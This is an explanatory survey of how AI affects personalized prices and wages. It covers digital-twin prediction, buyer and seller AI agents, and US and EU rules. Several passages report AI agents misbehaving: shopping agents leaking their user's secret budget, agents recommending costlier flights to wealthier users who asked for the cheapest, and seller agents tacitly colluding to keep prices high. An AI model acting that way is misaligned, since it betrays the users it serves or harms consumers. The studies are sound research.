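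The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers chose the reservation prices themselves, so it shows that a model can infer the budget a description implies, not the most a real person would pay. A real audiophile might already own two good pairs and pay no more than $100 for a third. The conversations also couldn't confirm the $500 figure, because the most expensive pair cost $399.99. When Alavi and Nozari wrote three different descriptions of a consumer with a $300 limit, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the buyer and the estimator may have shared assumptions about how students and audiophiles shop that don't hold for real ones.

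### Predicting what a particular person would buy

A harder test is to predict real people's answers. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model a long record about one person and asking it to answer as that person would.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used a survey in which Americans answered about 500 questions on their personality, finances and habits, and also said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43. They tested predictions of these purchase answers for 30 people and 20 products. GPT-5.4, given the rest of a person's survey, was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best method was right 62% to 63% of the time, while people who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer 85% of the time. Even a correct yes or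 no doesn't reveal the most the person would pay.

Purchases seem to be harder to predict than most things people say about themselves. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the survey, reports an average accuracy of 72% across 17 kinds of question, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. GPT-5.4's 61% accuracy on purchases is only about 72% of the corresponding rate for purchases. The comparison is rough because many of the other questions give partial credit for a near miss.

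Giving partial credit for near misses can make a digital twin look more accurate than it is. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues put new questions to people from the same survey and to their twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy score was 75%, but random answers scored 63%. Twins built from just 14 demographic facts did as well as twins built from the whole survey.

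The full survey did help the twins to rank people. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Even 0.20 is weak, since the twins' answers then account for only about 4% of the variation between people. A shop might use these rankings to choose slightly better who gets a coupon, but it couldn't use them to work out the highest price each customer would accept. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the outcomes. In pricing, that would hide the customers willing to pay unusually high prices, who are the most profitable to find. Most of this work used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but the newer models Peng and colleagues tried were no better.

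Two other studies used older models and came closer to measuring what people would pay or choose. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) asked three models to predict how much 522 Koreans in their thirties would pay for a concert and an art exhibition if they could name their own price. The models had answers to 65 questions about each person's background and tastes. They predicted the exact amount 4% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the method. This is a strict test, because a guess that is off by a few cents counts as a miss. The amounts are also not quite reservation prices, since people who can name their own price may offer less than the most they would pay. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model predicted 77% of people's choices in a survey about home heating, which the researchers considered too low for practical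 use.

In all of these tests, people said what they would do without having to pay for it. Their real purchases could be easier or harder to predict.

### Predicting averages

Errors about individuals partly cancel out in a group, so models should do better with averages. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a model's accuracy about a group as the number of randomly chosen people a researcher would have to survey to get an equally accurate result. The paper reports 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21 for GPT-6 Astra, the best models tested. If half of all customers would buy a product, a survey of 23 people would typically miss the true share by about 10 percentage points.

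The questions came from general surveys, not pricing studies. The tenth of questions with the largest errors accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A firm that asked a model about a new product might not know whether its question was one the model would get badly wrong.

Simulated customers could help a firm with no sales yet decide which prices to test, but they would add little for a firm that can test prices on thousands of real customers, as ZipRecruiter did. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models travel choices and calculated how much those choices implied a traveler would pay for features such as a better view. The amounts were generally higher than those in studies of people, although different instructions could change them. A hotel that used such a model in place of its guests would probably set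 its prices too high unless it corrected for this bias.

### Predicting reservation wages

For wages, the clearest results also concern averages. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses a field experiment in which Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais asked applicants for a call-center job to choose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at various rates of pay. Fewer applicants choose the alternative as its pay falls, and the rate of that decline shows how much pay they would give up for it.

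Language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other, as if all applicants had nearly the same limit. The best "decision models", which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text, reproduced the gradual decline. An employer could use such a model to estimate how many people would take the job at $17 instead of $19, but the test did not examine whether a model could identify them.

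*HouseholdBench* comes closest to testing predictions for individual workers. Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) built it from six surveys of US households, and one of its 32 tasks is to predict the lowest hourly wage each respondent says they would accept. It is one of ten tasks in a group that also covers spending, earnings and house prices. Across the group, the best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an average error 14% lower than a simple rule that assumes no change, while a conventional statistical model trained separately on each task had an error 21% lower than the rule. These averages don't show how accurately either model predicted the lowest wage each respondent would accept.

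No published test seems to compare a language model's estimate of a worker's reservation wage with the offers the worker then accepts and refuses, although the data for one exist. *Worker Utility as Hysteresis* (2026) analyzes 36,891 offers of short shifts on a Polish gig platform that raised or lowered pay by 10% to 20% for randomly selected clients. Workers accepted 84% of the offers. A model that always predicted "accept" would therefore be right 84% of the time without helping the platform work out how far it could cut anyone's pay. A useful test would check whether a model can identify the workers who still accept when pay is 20% lower.

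### What more capable AI could add

More data about a person doesn't always improve predictions. Deng and colleagues' best method used only seven survey answers, about spending habits and a taste for unusual brands, along with instructions on when each was relevant. A small model did better with these than with the full survey. More capable models may be better at finding the few relevant facts in a long record by themselves.

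Records of similar decisions seem to help more. Huang and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on about 100,000 household records and averaged 16 of its predictions for each case. This reduced its error on numerical tasks by 24%, enough to beat every larger language model in the comparison. But it did worse than the leading models on the group of tasks left out of its training, which includes reservation wages. A retailer or ride-hailing company with years of transactions has records of similar decisions, so its predictions could be much better than those of a twin built from a survey. The company could also use language models to turn emails, reviews and customer service chats into data for its existing pricing model.

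Conversation could reveal facts that no purchase history contains. A sales chatbot can ask what a customer needs, when they need it and what else they are considering. A customer who tells it that her laptop died the day before a deadline has revealed a lot about the most she would pay for a new one. People might say less if they suspected that their answers affected the price.

A firm could also design its offers to learn more about a person's limit. Suppose a shop knows only that a customer's limit is between $16 and $24. The customer's response to a single offer at $20 cuts that range in half. If the shop instead offers four versions of the product, priced so that people with different limits pick different versions, one choice can narrow the range to $2. For an item that costs $8, the share of surplus the shop could capture on the next sale would rise from 67% to about 92%. Offering four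 versions also looks less like a test than changing the price repeatedly does. The method fails if customers choose mainly by taste, or if their limits have changed by the next visit.

### Valuations that change

In the survey that Deng and colleagues used, people asked twice about the same product at the same price contradicted themselves 15% of the time. If each answer is partly a matter of chance, a model given every person's exact probability of saying yes to every product would be right between 85% of the time, if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few close decisions, and 92%, if it is spread across all of them. Current predictions are far less accurate than that, so better AI has a lot of room to improve them, but some error would remain.

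That error limits how much surplus a shop can capture, just as hourly changes in drivers' reservation wages limit how much a ride-hailing platform can capture. The shop might learn to adjust its prices for payday or a rainy evening, but probably not for an argument the customer had that morning.

Some choices don't reflect how much a person values the options. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25% to 30% of the job applicants in their experiment were inattentive and chose at random.

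What people will pay also depends on what else is on offer. An option often becomes more popular when a shop adds a similar but worse one beside it, or when it falls in the middle of the range. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested did not reproduce either effect. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for ordinary products. Students with high digits bid considerably more. Because the digits helped to create the price each student would pay, it is hard to argue that the students had a definite reservation price beforehand that better AI could have discovered.

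### Raising a reservation price instead of reading it

If an offer can help create a person's reservation price, a firm can try to change that price instead of predicting it, which can leave a buyer worse off than if she had bought nothing. Suppose an item costs a shop $8 and is worth $20 to a shopper. If the shop discovers her limit and charges $20, it captures the whole $12 gain from the trade and she breaks even. If the shop convinces her that the item is worth $26 and charges that, it makes $18 and she loses $6. The shop has then captured 150% of the gain, whereas accurate prediction alone could capture at most 100%.

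Persuasion harms buyers when it gives them false beliefs, but it can also help them. If a shopper learns that an item has a useful feature she didn't know about, she becomes willing to pay more because the item is worth more to her than she thought.

Daron Acemoglu and three coauthors model that harm in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. In their model, a platform recommends products to a user who learns only gradually how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and AI lets the platform predict which ones will look good to this user. If the gloss wears off quickly, users benefit from the platform's AI. If it lasts, the platform profits by recommending glossy products of low quality, and users are worse off. A wider range of products makes the problem worse, because it gives the platform more glossy ones to choose from. By this reasoning,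 people would be safer buying lunch, which they can judge right away, than buying an insurance policy whose gaps they may not notice for years.

To do this, a firm needs to know which message works on whom, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of anyone's reservation price. It can learn which messages work by testing them, much as Instacart varied the crossed-out "original" prices beside its discounts.

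Reservation wages depend on beliefs too. In *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), job seekers whose view of the median wage on offer was 10 percentage points more optimistic had 2.3% higher reservation wages. This is only a correlation, but *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which a motivational message raised reservation wages by 1.9% on average, or 38 cents an hour for someone who would work for $20.

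The message was meant to raise job seekers' expectations, but an employer would gain by lowering them. A recruitment chatbot could tell applicants that few other firms are hiring, and tailor the wording to each one. Applicants have reason to distrust such a claim from an employer, and the effect might be as small as that of the motivational message. But if a worker who could earn $17 elsewhere comes to believe she could get only $14, she may accept $14. She would then lose $3 an hour, and a record of the offers she had accepted would make $14 look like her true reservation wage.

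## What changes when consumers and workers have AI agents

A worker whose recruiter says that few firms are hiring could ask her own AI agent to check. If the agent finds her an offer of $17 an hour from another firm, she has no reason to accept the recruiter's $14. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues more generally that agents could help buyers and workers in this way. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices and negotiating terms, shape how firms are organized. An agent can find prices and negotiate very cheaply. It can ask dozens of sellers for quotes at once and haggle for months without taking up anyone's time.

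Easier search gives consumers and workers better alternatives. In the model with two firms at opposite ends of a mile-long line, when travel costs $4 a mile, the firms charge $4 if everyone pays the same price and an average of $2 if prices are personalized. If agents made ordering from either firm so easy that the travel cost fell to $1 a mile, those prices would fall to $1 and 50 cents. Workers could gain in a similar way, because an agent that applied to several firms in the same week could get them to bid against each other from the start.

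Shahidi and colleagues are less sure who would end up with the gains. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. An agent also cannot change its user's tastes, and if it finds the product its user likes best, the seller may even be able to charge more for it.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes one way shopping agents could raise prices. In its model, people who compare products themselves can give too little weight to differences in quality, which holds prices down. An agent gives quality its full weight. Suppose a premium product is worth $6 more to shoppers than the ordinary one, but they treat the difference as $4. Its seller can charge only $4 extra when shoppers choose for themselves, but may be able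 to charge $6 extra when agents choose for them.

### A rule for refusing high prices

An agent can also protect its user by refusing to buy. If it bought whenever a product was worth at least its price, a seller that knew what the product was worth to each shopper could charge exactly that. Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, work out a rule that leaves buyers better off by turning down some good deals, which makes lower prices more profitable for sellers.

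Suppose an item is worth anything from $0 to $20 to a shopper, with every value equally likely, and the seller's cost could also be anything from $0 to $20. The shopper's AI agent knows what the item is worth to the shopper but not what it costs the seller. If the seller can't tell shoppers apart, the agent's best rule is to buy at a price *p* only if the item is worth at least 4*p* − 20 dollars, which means it never pays more than $10. At a price of $7, the agent buys if the item is worth at least $8. At $9, the item must be worth at least $16. Each extra dollar on the price raises this minimum by $4, so the seller loses sales quickly by charging more. At very low prices, the agent even buys some items worth less than their price, which rewards the seller for keeping prices down.

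If the seller can see what the item is worth to each shopper, a shopper's best rule is to pay no more than half of that value. The table shows the average results per shopper for a seller whose cost is $4.

| Agent's rule | Does the seller know each shopper's value? | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if worth the price | No | $3.20 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Buy if worth the price | Yes | $6.40 | $0 | $0 |
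| Protective rule | No | $1.80 | $4.20 | $0.40 |
| Protective rule | Yes | $1.80 | $4.20 | $0.40 |

Under the protective rule, the uninformed seller charges everyone $7. The informed seller charges each shopper half of what the item is worth to them, which also averages $7 among those who buy. Ichihashi and Smolin prove that, in general, if the agent's rule takes account of what the seller knows, extra information doesn't change the average price, the seller's profit, or total consumer surplus. The result also holds with several competing sellers. Extra information does change what individual shoppers pay. Someone who values the item at $20 pays $10 instead of $7, and someone who values it at $8 pays $4.

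The protection works only if the user fixes the agent's rule in advance, and sellers know the rule and believe the user will stick to it. A shopper whose agent refuses to pay $9 for something worth $15 misses a gain of $6 and will want to overrule the agent. If sellers expect shoppers to do that, the agent is back to the obvious rule, and the uninformed seller's price returns to $12.

The agent must also know how much the seller knows about the shopper, which the seller has good reason to hide. If the seller secretly learned each shopper's value while the agent kept using the rule for an uninformed seller, profit would rise from $1.80 to $3.50 and consumer surplus would fall from $4.20 to $2.50. An agent that knew the seller's exact cost could refuse to pay more than that and take the whole gain from the sale, the buyer's equivalent of perfect price discrimination. But if the true cost were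 slightly higher than the agent believed, there would be no sale.

### When two agents bargain

Tough bargaining rules for AI agents can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that estimate a product's value from different data. Suppose both agents follow the rule that the buyer should keep 30% of the value. The seller's agent thinks the item is worth $20 and offers it for $14. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $18 and will pay at most $12.60. They don't trade, even though both estimates are far above the $8 the item costs to make.

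The two agents disagree about the value, so evidence for the $20 estimate might help, but proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not. Xie's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real agents would get stuck.

Deals could also fail because people choose stubborn agents on purpose. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that you can often get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for one than you are. Such a person can be hard to find, but in theory anyone can program an AI agent to behave that way. If both sides do this, they may lose gains that two people bargaining for themselves would have shared.

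Sellers have a reason for restraint when they deal with the same buyers repeatedly. Xie describes a 2010 experiment by Anderson and Simester with customers who had recently paid more for an item that later went on sale. Showing them deeper discounts reduced their later orders by 14.8% over 28 months. A buying agent could remember every offer, including those it refused. In Xie's model, an offer above the buyer's limit therefore makes future sales less likely even if the buyer refuses it, as long as the agent can tell who made it.

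How good a deal someone gets also depends on the quality of their agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate sales of consumer products. Different models got significantly different deals for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the best agents could still outperform ordinary ones. An agent can also reveal the limit it is supposed to keep secret, as the shopping agents in Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment did.

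Unequal agents could therefore replace unequal information as a source of advantage. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it gets, so a good agent could cost more when the stakes are higher. This hardly matters for small purchases. If a shop and a shopper are dividing a gain of $12, neither would spend $5 on computing to win another $3. But the extra computing could pay for itself in negotiations over a house or a salary, and richer people could afford more of it.

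On the other hand, agents could reduce an older inequality in bargaining experience. A family buys a house perhaps once a decade, while the professionals it deals with negotiate sales every week. An agent that has learned from millions of transactions could give the family similar experience. People without an agent may be most at risk, and their position depends on how sellers respond when other customers get one.

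### Renting a car with and without an assistant

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated that response in a car rental market. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day, less than their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. Renters could avoid a refueling fee of up to $15 by filling the tank, and an add-on of up to $12 by canceling it online before a deadline buried in the contract.

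Half the renters then received an assistant that could cancel the add-on for them. With the companies' prices and fees frozen, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. When the same simulated markets ran with companies free to change both, the saving fell to $8.70. The companies cut their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered about 55% of the fee revenue they had lost.

Of the remaining $8.70 saving, $3.70 came from fewer failed bookings rather than lower prices. Renters without an assistant sometimes couldn't book any car and had to spend $120 on taxis, which almost never happened to renters with one. The companies had little reason to compete this saving away, because they also gain from completed rentals.

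In the simulation with language models, renters without an assistant paid an average of $0.40 more a day, with a margin of error running from a saving of $0.60 to a cost of $1.30. A simpler simulation, in which renters and companies followed fixed rules, predicted an increase of $3.60. The daily rate went up for everyone, but the companies also dropped some of the fees for everyone, which roughly offset the higher rate. The finding is fragile, because the first ten markets showed an increase of about $1.70 and the next twenty showed none.

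The result also depended on which programs played the roles. When the renters were simple programs that didn't read contracts, renters without an assistant paid $5.60 more. When a different family of language models played every role, renters without an assistant paid $4.70 less. Real renters may be closer to the simple programs. The language models read the terms on 83% of days, while a study of real shoppers found that at most 1% opened a software license.

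The companies in the simulation could not see who had an assistant, so they had to offer everyone the same terms. A company that could tell who had one could lower its fees only for those customers. It could also make the assistants less useful by requiring customers to cancel by phone. That requirement reduced the share of add-ons that assisted renters canceled in time from 97% to 13%.

### Agents that spend more for richer users

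A seller doesn't need to know how much a customer can afford if the customer's own agent acts on that information. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether agents do this in about 325,000 runs with 13 models. The agents recommended flights, health insurance plans and graduate programs to 32 invented users, who made the same requests but had different finances, jobs and health. Depending on the run, an agent could look up facts about the user or read the user's emails. It then chose five options from a fixed list of 200.

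Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category where they gave enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight between Denver and Chicago and $284 a month for health insurance. This could be good service, since wealthier travelers may prefer a direct flight or a better seat.

Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. In a test of that request, the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended cost an average of $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These are averages over five recommendations, so a small gap doesn't mean a wealthy user had to pay more. All three models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and the test doesn't show whether the newer ones behave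 better.

Users could partly protect themselves. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding financial information also removed most of the gap, but hiding only the user's job did not. For some models, hiding the job widened the gap in insurance.

No airline in the test changed a price. Second-degree price discrimination normally relies on customers to sort themselves by choosing among the seller's options. An agent that assumes its user can afford more does this sorting for the seller, and may choose an option that is worse for the user than the one they would have chosen.

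### Sellers with agents of their own

Sellers' agents could raise prices without any personal data if they learned to compete less. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated firms with identical products, where every buyer chooses the cheapest firm. In theory, prices should end up close to cost, and most conventional pricing algorithms eventually reach that level. The results for language models depended on the information the models received.

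When two agents set a new price every period and saw the full history of both firms' prices, consumers kept 15% of the surplus. When the agents updated their prices only every 25 or 50 periods and saw only summaries of their own results, consumers kept 95%. Further tests in a market with different products suggested that the information the agents saw was the main cause of the higher prices. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history each removed roughly half of the price increase.

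The agents' notes suggest a reason. Agents with the full history often wrote about avoiding price wars, and some rejected a profitable price cut because the rival might cut its price too. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reveal what drives a model's choices.

In the first case, the firms took 85% of the surplus with no information about any buyer, while ZipRecruiter would have captured only 30% with personalized prices. The comparison makes the simulated firms look more successful than they would be in a real market, because the total gain in the simulation is fixed, whereas high uniform prices in a real market would drive some buyers away. But if sellers' agents stop competing, a better estimate of the most each customer would pay also becomes more valuable, because no rival's offer keeps the price below that amount.

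A firm may have other reasons to adopt a language model. Against four conventional algorithms, the agents that saw only summaries earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit, mainly by undercutting a slower rival. Consumers still kept 72% to 84% of the surplus. Prices may stay fairly low while only one firm has such an agent and rise if its competitors get one too, depending on how the firms set up their agents. Having more competitors might not prevent that rise. Four agents with full price histories settled at the highest price allowed, but this happened in a single run, which is weak evidence.

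The risk could be greater if competitors buy their agents from the same supplier. Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them $8, and a shopper would pay $20 for it. If the shops' agents undercut each other, the price falls to about $8. If both shops use an agent that never undercuts a copy of itself, they can both charge $20 and share a gain of $12 without communicating. The supplier can then take part of that gain in fees. Hadfield and Koh call this "backdoor collusion". They raise it as a possibility without giving an example of a supplier doing it, but they cite research in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level in the laboratory and in real markets.

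Agents that can read each other's code could also make promises that people can't. In theory, two such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each can check that the other will. Personalized pricing can be such a dilemma for firms, as in the earlier example with 100 buyers. Firms whose agents could verify each other's code might agree to stop personalizing prices, and their customers would then pay more on average.

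### Cover letters written by AI

Evidence about workers comes from a tool much simpler than an AI agent. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short jobs, gave members on certain plans a button that wrote a cover letter for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analyzed 5.8 million bids for programming and marketing jobs from the months before and after the button was introduced.

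The tool made cover letters match job posts much more closely, especially for freelancers who had previously sent generic letters. Employers then relied less on the letters. The correlation between how well a letter matched the post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, while the correlation between a freelancer's reputation score and employer replies rose by 22%. This change probably favors established freelancers over newcomers.

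Pay barely changed, as measured by the average bid and the average winning bid, and the share of jobs filled also stayed about the same. Cui and colleagues conclude that how firms and workers split the surplus did not change meaningfully in the short run, though they call this result preliminary.

The tool mainly helped freelancers compete with one another for jobs that attracted an average of 51 bids each. It did not find them other work or advise them on how much to ask for, so it did not improve their outside options. An agent that negotiated pay or gathered several offers at once might help more. But if everyone had one, employers could receive far more applications and find it harder and more expensive to choose among them.

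### Who controls the agent and what it costs

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. An independent agent can compare Amazon with Walmart. An agent that Amazon runs has better access to Amazon's data and is easier to use, but it may favor products that earn Amazon more or overlook other shops. (One of the paper's five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.)

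Platforms can also refuse to deal with independent agents. A driver's agent could compare Uber's offers with Lyft's only if it had access to both apps. Being able to compare offers could be worth a lot to drivers, since Caldwell and Oehlsen's estimates imply a much smaller wage markdown for those with access to a competing platform.

The two kinds of agent are not always easy to tell apart. Amazon's Buy for Me service, for example, already buys from outside merchants at a customer's request. Guo and colleagues model a platform that earns commissions on the products it hosts but whose AI can also reach an outside seller. In their model, the AI design that earns the platform the most can leave consumers better or worse off than without AI.

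Even if an agent serves its user faithfully, its supplier may keep much of what the agent saves. If an assistant saves a renter $8.70 a day and nobody else offers one as good, its supplier could charge almost $8.70 a day. The same applies to AI that firms buy. If better predictions let the shop with the $8 cost raise its price from $16 to $19, an AI supplier with no competitors could charge the shop nearly $3 a sale, so most of the extra $3 the shopper pays would go to the supplier.

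*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an AI supplier with market power that can charge businesses a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The supplier usually raises these fees until adopting the AI is only just worthwhile. Suppose the AI is worth $3 on each of a shop's 1,000 sales. The supplier can charge up to $3 per sale, or $3,000 for access. If a regulator caps the fee at $1 per sale, the supplier can add a $2,000 access fee and lose nothing. The form of the fee still affects consumers, because usage fees raise firms' prices and access fees reduce the number of firms in the market.

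Competition between suppliers would limit these charges. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cost less than human agents because a company can copy software at almost no cost. Some suppliers may give agents away and earn money from advertising or related services instead. But a free agent won't necessarily act in its user's interest. A supplier that takes a 5% commission from shops earns $1 when the user pays $20 for an item, but only 70 cents when the agent finds the same item for $14.

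## Laws and policies on personalized prices and pay

An AI agent protects only the person who has one, while a law can protect everyone in a market, including people who would never find out that their price or pay was personalized. Such a law can also raise some people's prices or cause others to lose their jobs. By December 2026, several US states and cities had restricted personalized prices, and the EU had adopted rules on how platforms use algorithms to set pay.

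### Requiring a notice

Disclosure is the mildest of these policies. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). A company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this notice near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

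The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, defines personal data as any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. It exempts insurers, many financial firms and discounts for existing subscribers. A ride-hailing company doesn't have to give the notice if it uses location only to calculate a fare from the length of the trip. The state attorney general must give a company time to fix a violation before asking a court to fine it up to $1,000 per violation. Retailers challenged the law, but a federal judge ruled that the required notice was factually accurate, according to Gadget Review's *NYC Just Forced Companies to Admit They’re Spying on You*.

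The notice helps customers most when they can buy elsewhere. Suppose the seller with five buyers charges each their reservation price of $10, $8, $6, $4 or $2. The $10 buyer learns from the notice that her data affected her price, but not that the others pay less. If another shop charges everyone $6, she now has a reason to look there and could save $4. If no other shop sells the item, she can only pay or go without. The $2 buyer sees the same notice, although he can afford the item only because the price is personalized.

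Price information can change what people do if it is specific enough. In an experiment on the ticket website StubHub, Tom Blake and colleagues found that customers who saw fees only at checkout spent about 20% more than those who saw them from the start. New York's notice gives no dollar amount, so it would probably have a smaller effect. It could still discourage companies from personalizing prices if they expect customers to resent the practice.

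The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a draft published on August 19, sets a higher standard. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, as in a grocery store, a company should disclose that a price is personalized, what the personalization is based on and which types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably be misleading. A company would probably meet the standard by explaining that the price reflects an estimate of the most the customer would pay, based on earlier purchases from the same account. New York's notice would probably be too vague.

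The draft gives examples of personalized prices that would raise legal concerns if companies did not adequately disclose them. A hotel might charge a guest more because data suggest she is traveling to a funeral. A ride-hailing company might charge a passenger more because he has no competitor's app on his phone. In both cases, the company would profit from knowing that the customer has no good alternative.

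The FTC's commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and took comments until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). There was no sign of a final version by mid-November, and even a final version would not be binding. The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright. In each case, it would have to prove that a company broke an existing law, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

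Some critics want the FTC to go further. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the agency should limit harmful uses of personal data and give people control over how companies use their data to set prices. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asked the FTC whether the policy covers undisclosed discounts as well as higher prices. It also noted that a detailed explanation may not fit beside a price.

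Another weakness is that the standard depends on what customers expect. If personalized prices became so common that shoppers assumed everyone saw a different price, companies could argue that they no longer needed to disclose them.

### New York City's ban

On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban what it calls surveillance pricing. On December 4 the bill was still awaiting the mayor's signature, according to intro.nyc's bill tracker, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban, according to Kim's *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026). Under the city's charter, a bill also becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The ban takes effect a year after the bill becomes law, probably in December 2027.

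The bill covers any price that an algorithm sets, even in part, by using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same product. Telling customers about it doesn't make it legal. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) describes the main exceptions:

- Loyalty programs that customers choose to join can base rewards on past purchases, as long as the company doesn't combine that history with other personal data.
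- Companies can offer discounts to groups such as veterans, seniors and teachers, or for birthdays, if customers volunteer the information.
- Insurance, prices based on credit reports, and prices that state or federal law authorizes are exempt.
- Companies can use a location that the customer provides to calculate trip and delivery fees or to measure local supply and demand.

The definition may not cover random price tests like Instacart's, which the company said used no personal data. But to keep each shopper in the same test group, a company has to recognize the shopper's account or device, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as using personal data.

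The bill's maximum fine is $1,000 per violation. If personalization earns a shop an extra $3 per sale, maximum fines exceed the extra earnings only if the city catches the shop on at least one sale in 333. Outsiders can't easily detect personalized prices, but the bill would make detection easier by letting customers ask which personal data a company considered and how. A business with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that operates mainly from physical premises in the city could avoid a fine for a first violation by correcting it and refunding customers within 30 days.

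### What a ban would do to five buyers

If the seller with five buyers has been charging each one the most they would pay, a ban on personalized prices makes it go back to its best uniform price of $6. Consumer surplus rises from zero to $6, but the $4 and $2 buyers no longer buy. Those two lose no surplus, because they had none, but the total gains from trade fall by $6.

A law could instead allow personalized discounts but forbid prices above the list price. If the list price stays at $6, the first three buyers pay that, and the other two get discounts. Everyone buys, and consumers still have a surplus of $6. But the seller can gain by raising the list price, as the table shows.

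| Rule | List price | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any personalized price allowed | None | $30 | $0 | 5 |
| Personalized prices banned | $6 | $18 | $6 | 3 |
| Only discounts allowed | $6 | $24 | $6 | 5 |
| Only discounts allowed | $8 | $28 | $2 | 5 |
| Only discounts allowed | $10 | $30 | $0 | 5 |

If the seller sets a list price of $10, it can again charge each buyer the most they would pay, because every personalized price counts as a discount. A regulator could try to prevent this by requiring that more than half of buyers pay the list price. The seller would then earn the most with a list price of $6, because at $8 it could sell only three items and would earn $22. If the rule required only that half of buyers pay the list price, the seller could set it at $8, give two people discounts, refuse to sell to the $2 buyer and earn $26. Consumer surplus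 would fall to $2, so a small change in the rule can remove most of the benefit to buyers.

New York City's bill would restrict discounts rather than list prices. It would bar a shop from offering someone a coupon because her browsing suggested a tight budget. The bill exempts loyalty programs, so shops could still base rewards on past purchases, which may be some of their most useful data.

A ban on personalized pricing also does not stop a firm from charging everyone a more profitable uniform price. Under such a law, ZipRecruiter could still have raised its price from $99 to $327 for all customers.

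### The arguments for and against a ban

Arguments for a ban concern both surplus and privacy. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that testified in favor of New York City's bill, argues that companies can use what they know about people's spending to charge each person the most they will pay. No public case has shown a company coming close to this, but lawmakers may want to act before one does.

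Another argument concerns bargaining power. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that shoppers are losing the advantage of being anonymous when a seller sets the price. A shopper who would pay $20 can buy for $14 partly because the shop doesn't know who she is.

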